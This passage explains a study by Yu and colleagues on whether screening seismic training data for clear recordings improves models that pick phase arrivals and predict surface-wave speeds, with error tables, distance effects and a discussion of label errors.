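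The other task was to predict the speed of surface waves between two stations from the background vibrations that both record. Each pair of stations is a path. After five epochs, the models trained on screened paths had larger errors on both tests than those trained on the same number of random paths. Yu and colleagues then set aside some paths for validation and trained new models for 15 epochs. They also trained models on all 29,788 available paths, with the same number of updates (585). The table gives average errors in kilometres per second.

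| Training set | Paths | Uses of each path | Unfiltered test | Screened test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9,929 | 15 | 0.0418 | 0.0426 |
| Screened | 9,929 | 15 | 0.0406 | 0.0373 |
| All available | 29,788 | 4 or 5 | 0.0405 | 0.0414 |

With longer training, screening beat random selection, but on the unfiltered test, using all the paths worked just as well as screening, and which of the two did better varied between the three seeds. On the screened test, the screened models kept a 9.9% lead over the full-data models.

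About a third of the test paths pass the screen. If every path counts equally, the two averages imply that the models trained on screened data had an error of about 0.042 on the other two thirds, against 0.040 for the models trained on everything. The gain on clear recordings offset a loss on faint ones. Screening therefore suits a team that will only process clear recordings, although the full-data models might have improved with more than 585 updates.

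### Faint recordings and wrong labels

Seismic waves weaken as they travel, so screening for clear signals also favours shorter distances. In phase picking, screening reduced the median distance between earthquake and station from 113.8 to 94.9 km. For surface waves, it reduced the median path length from 426.5 to 305.6 km. Paths longer than 550 km made up about 31% of the random sets but only 10.5% of the screened set.

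Yu and colleagues tested whether distance explained the lack of a gain in phase picking. They built a control set with nearly the same distances as the screened set but the original mix of clear and faint recordings. The F1 scores were 0.7395 for screening and 0.7392 for the control, so selecting clear recordings gave no measurable gain on the unfiltered test. The two sets shared about 73% of their recordings, which limits how large a difference the test could detect. They did not run a similar control for surface waves.

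A clarity screen removes label errors only to the extent that faint recordings are mislabelled more often than loud ones, which the study did not measure. It deletes a faint arrival that a seismologist marked at exactly the right moment and keeps a loud one marked several seconds late. The number of recordings that pass also depends on how clarity is measured. Of 8,374 S-wave arrivals marked by people, 35% passed a threshold of 8.5 decibels when Yu and colleagues measured vertical motion, and 70% passed when they measured horizontal motion.

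A wrong label teaches the model a wrong answer, so correcting or removing it can help even when data are scarce. A model that has to detect distant earthquakes needs faint recordings with correct labels, because they teach it the right answers for hard inputs. If faintness makes the marked time less precise without biasing it, giving a faint recording less weight should work better than deleting it, as in the earlier averaging example, but Yu and colleagues did not test weighting.
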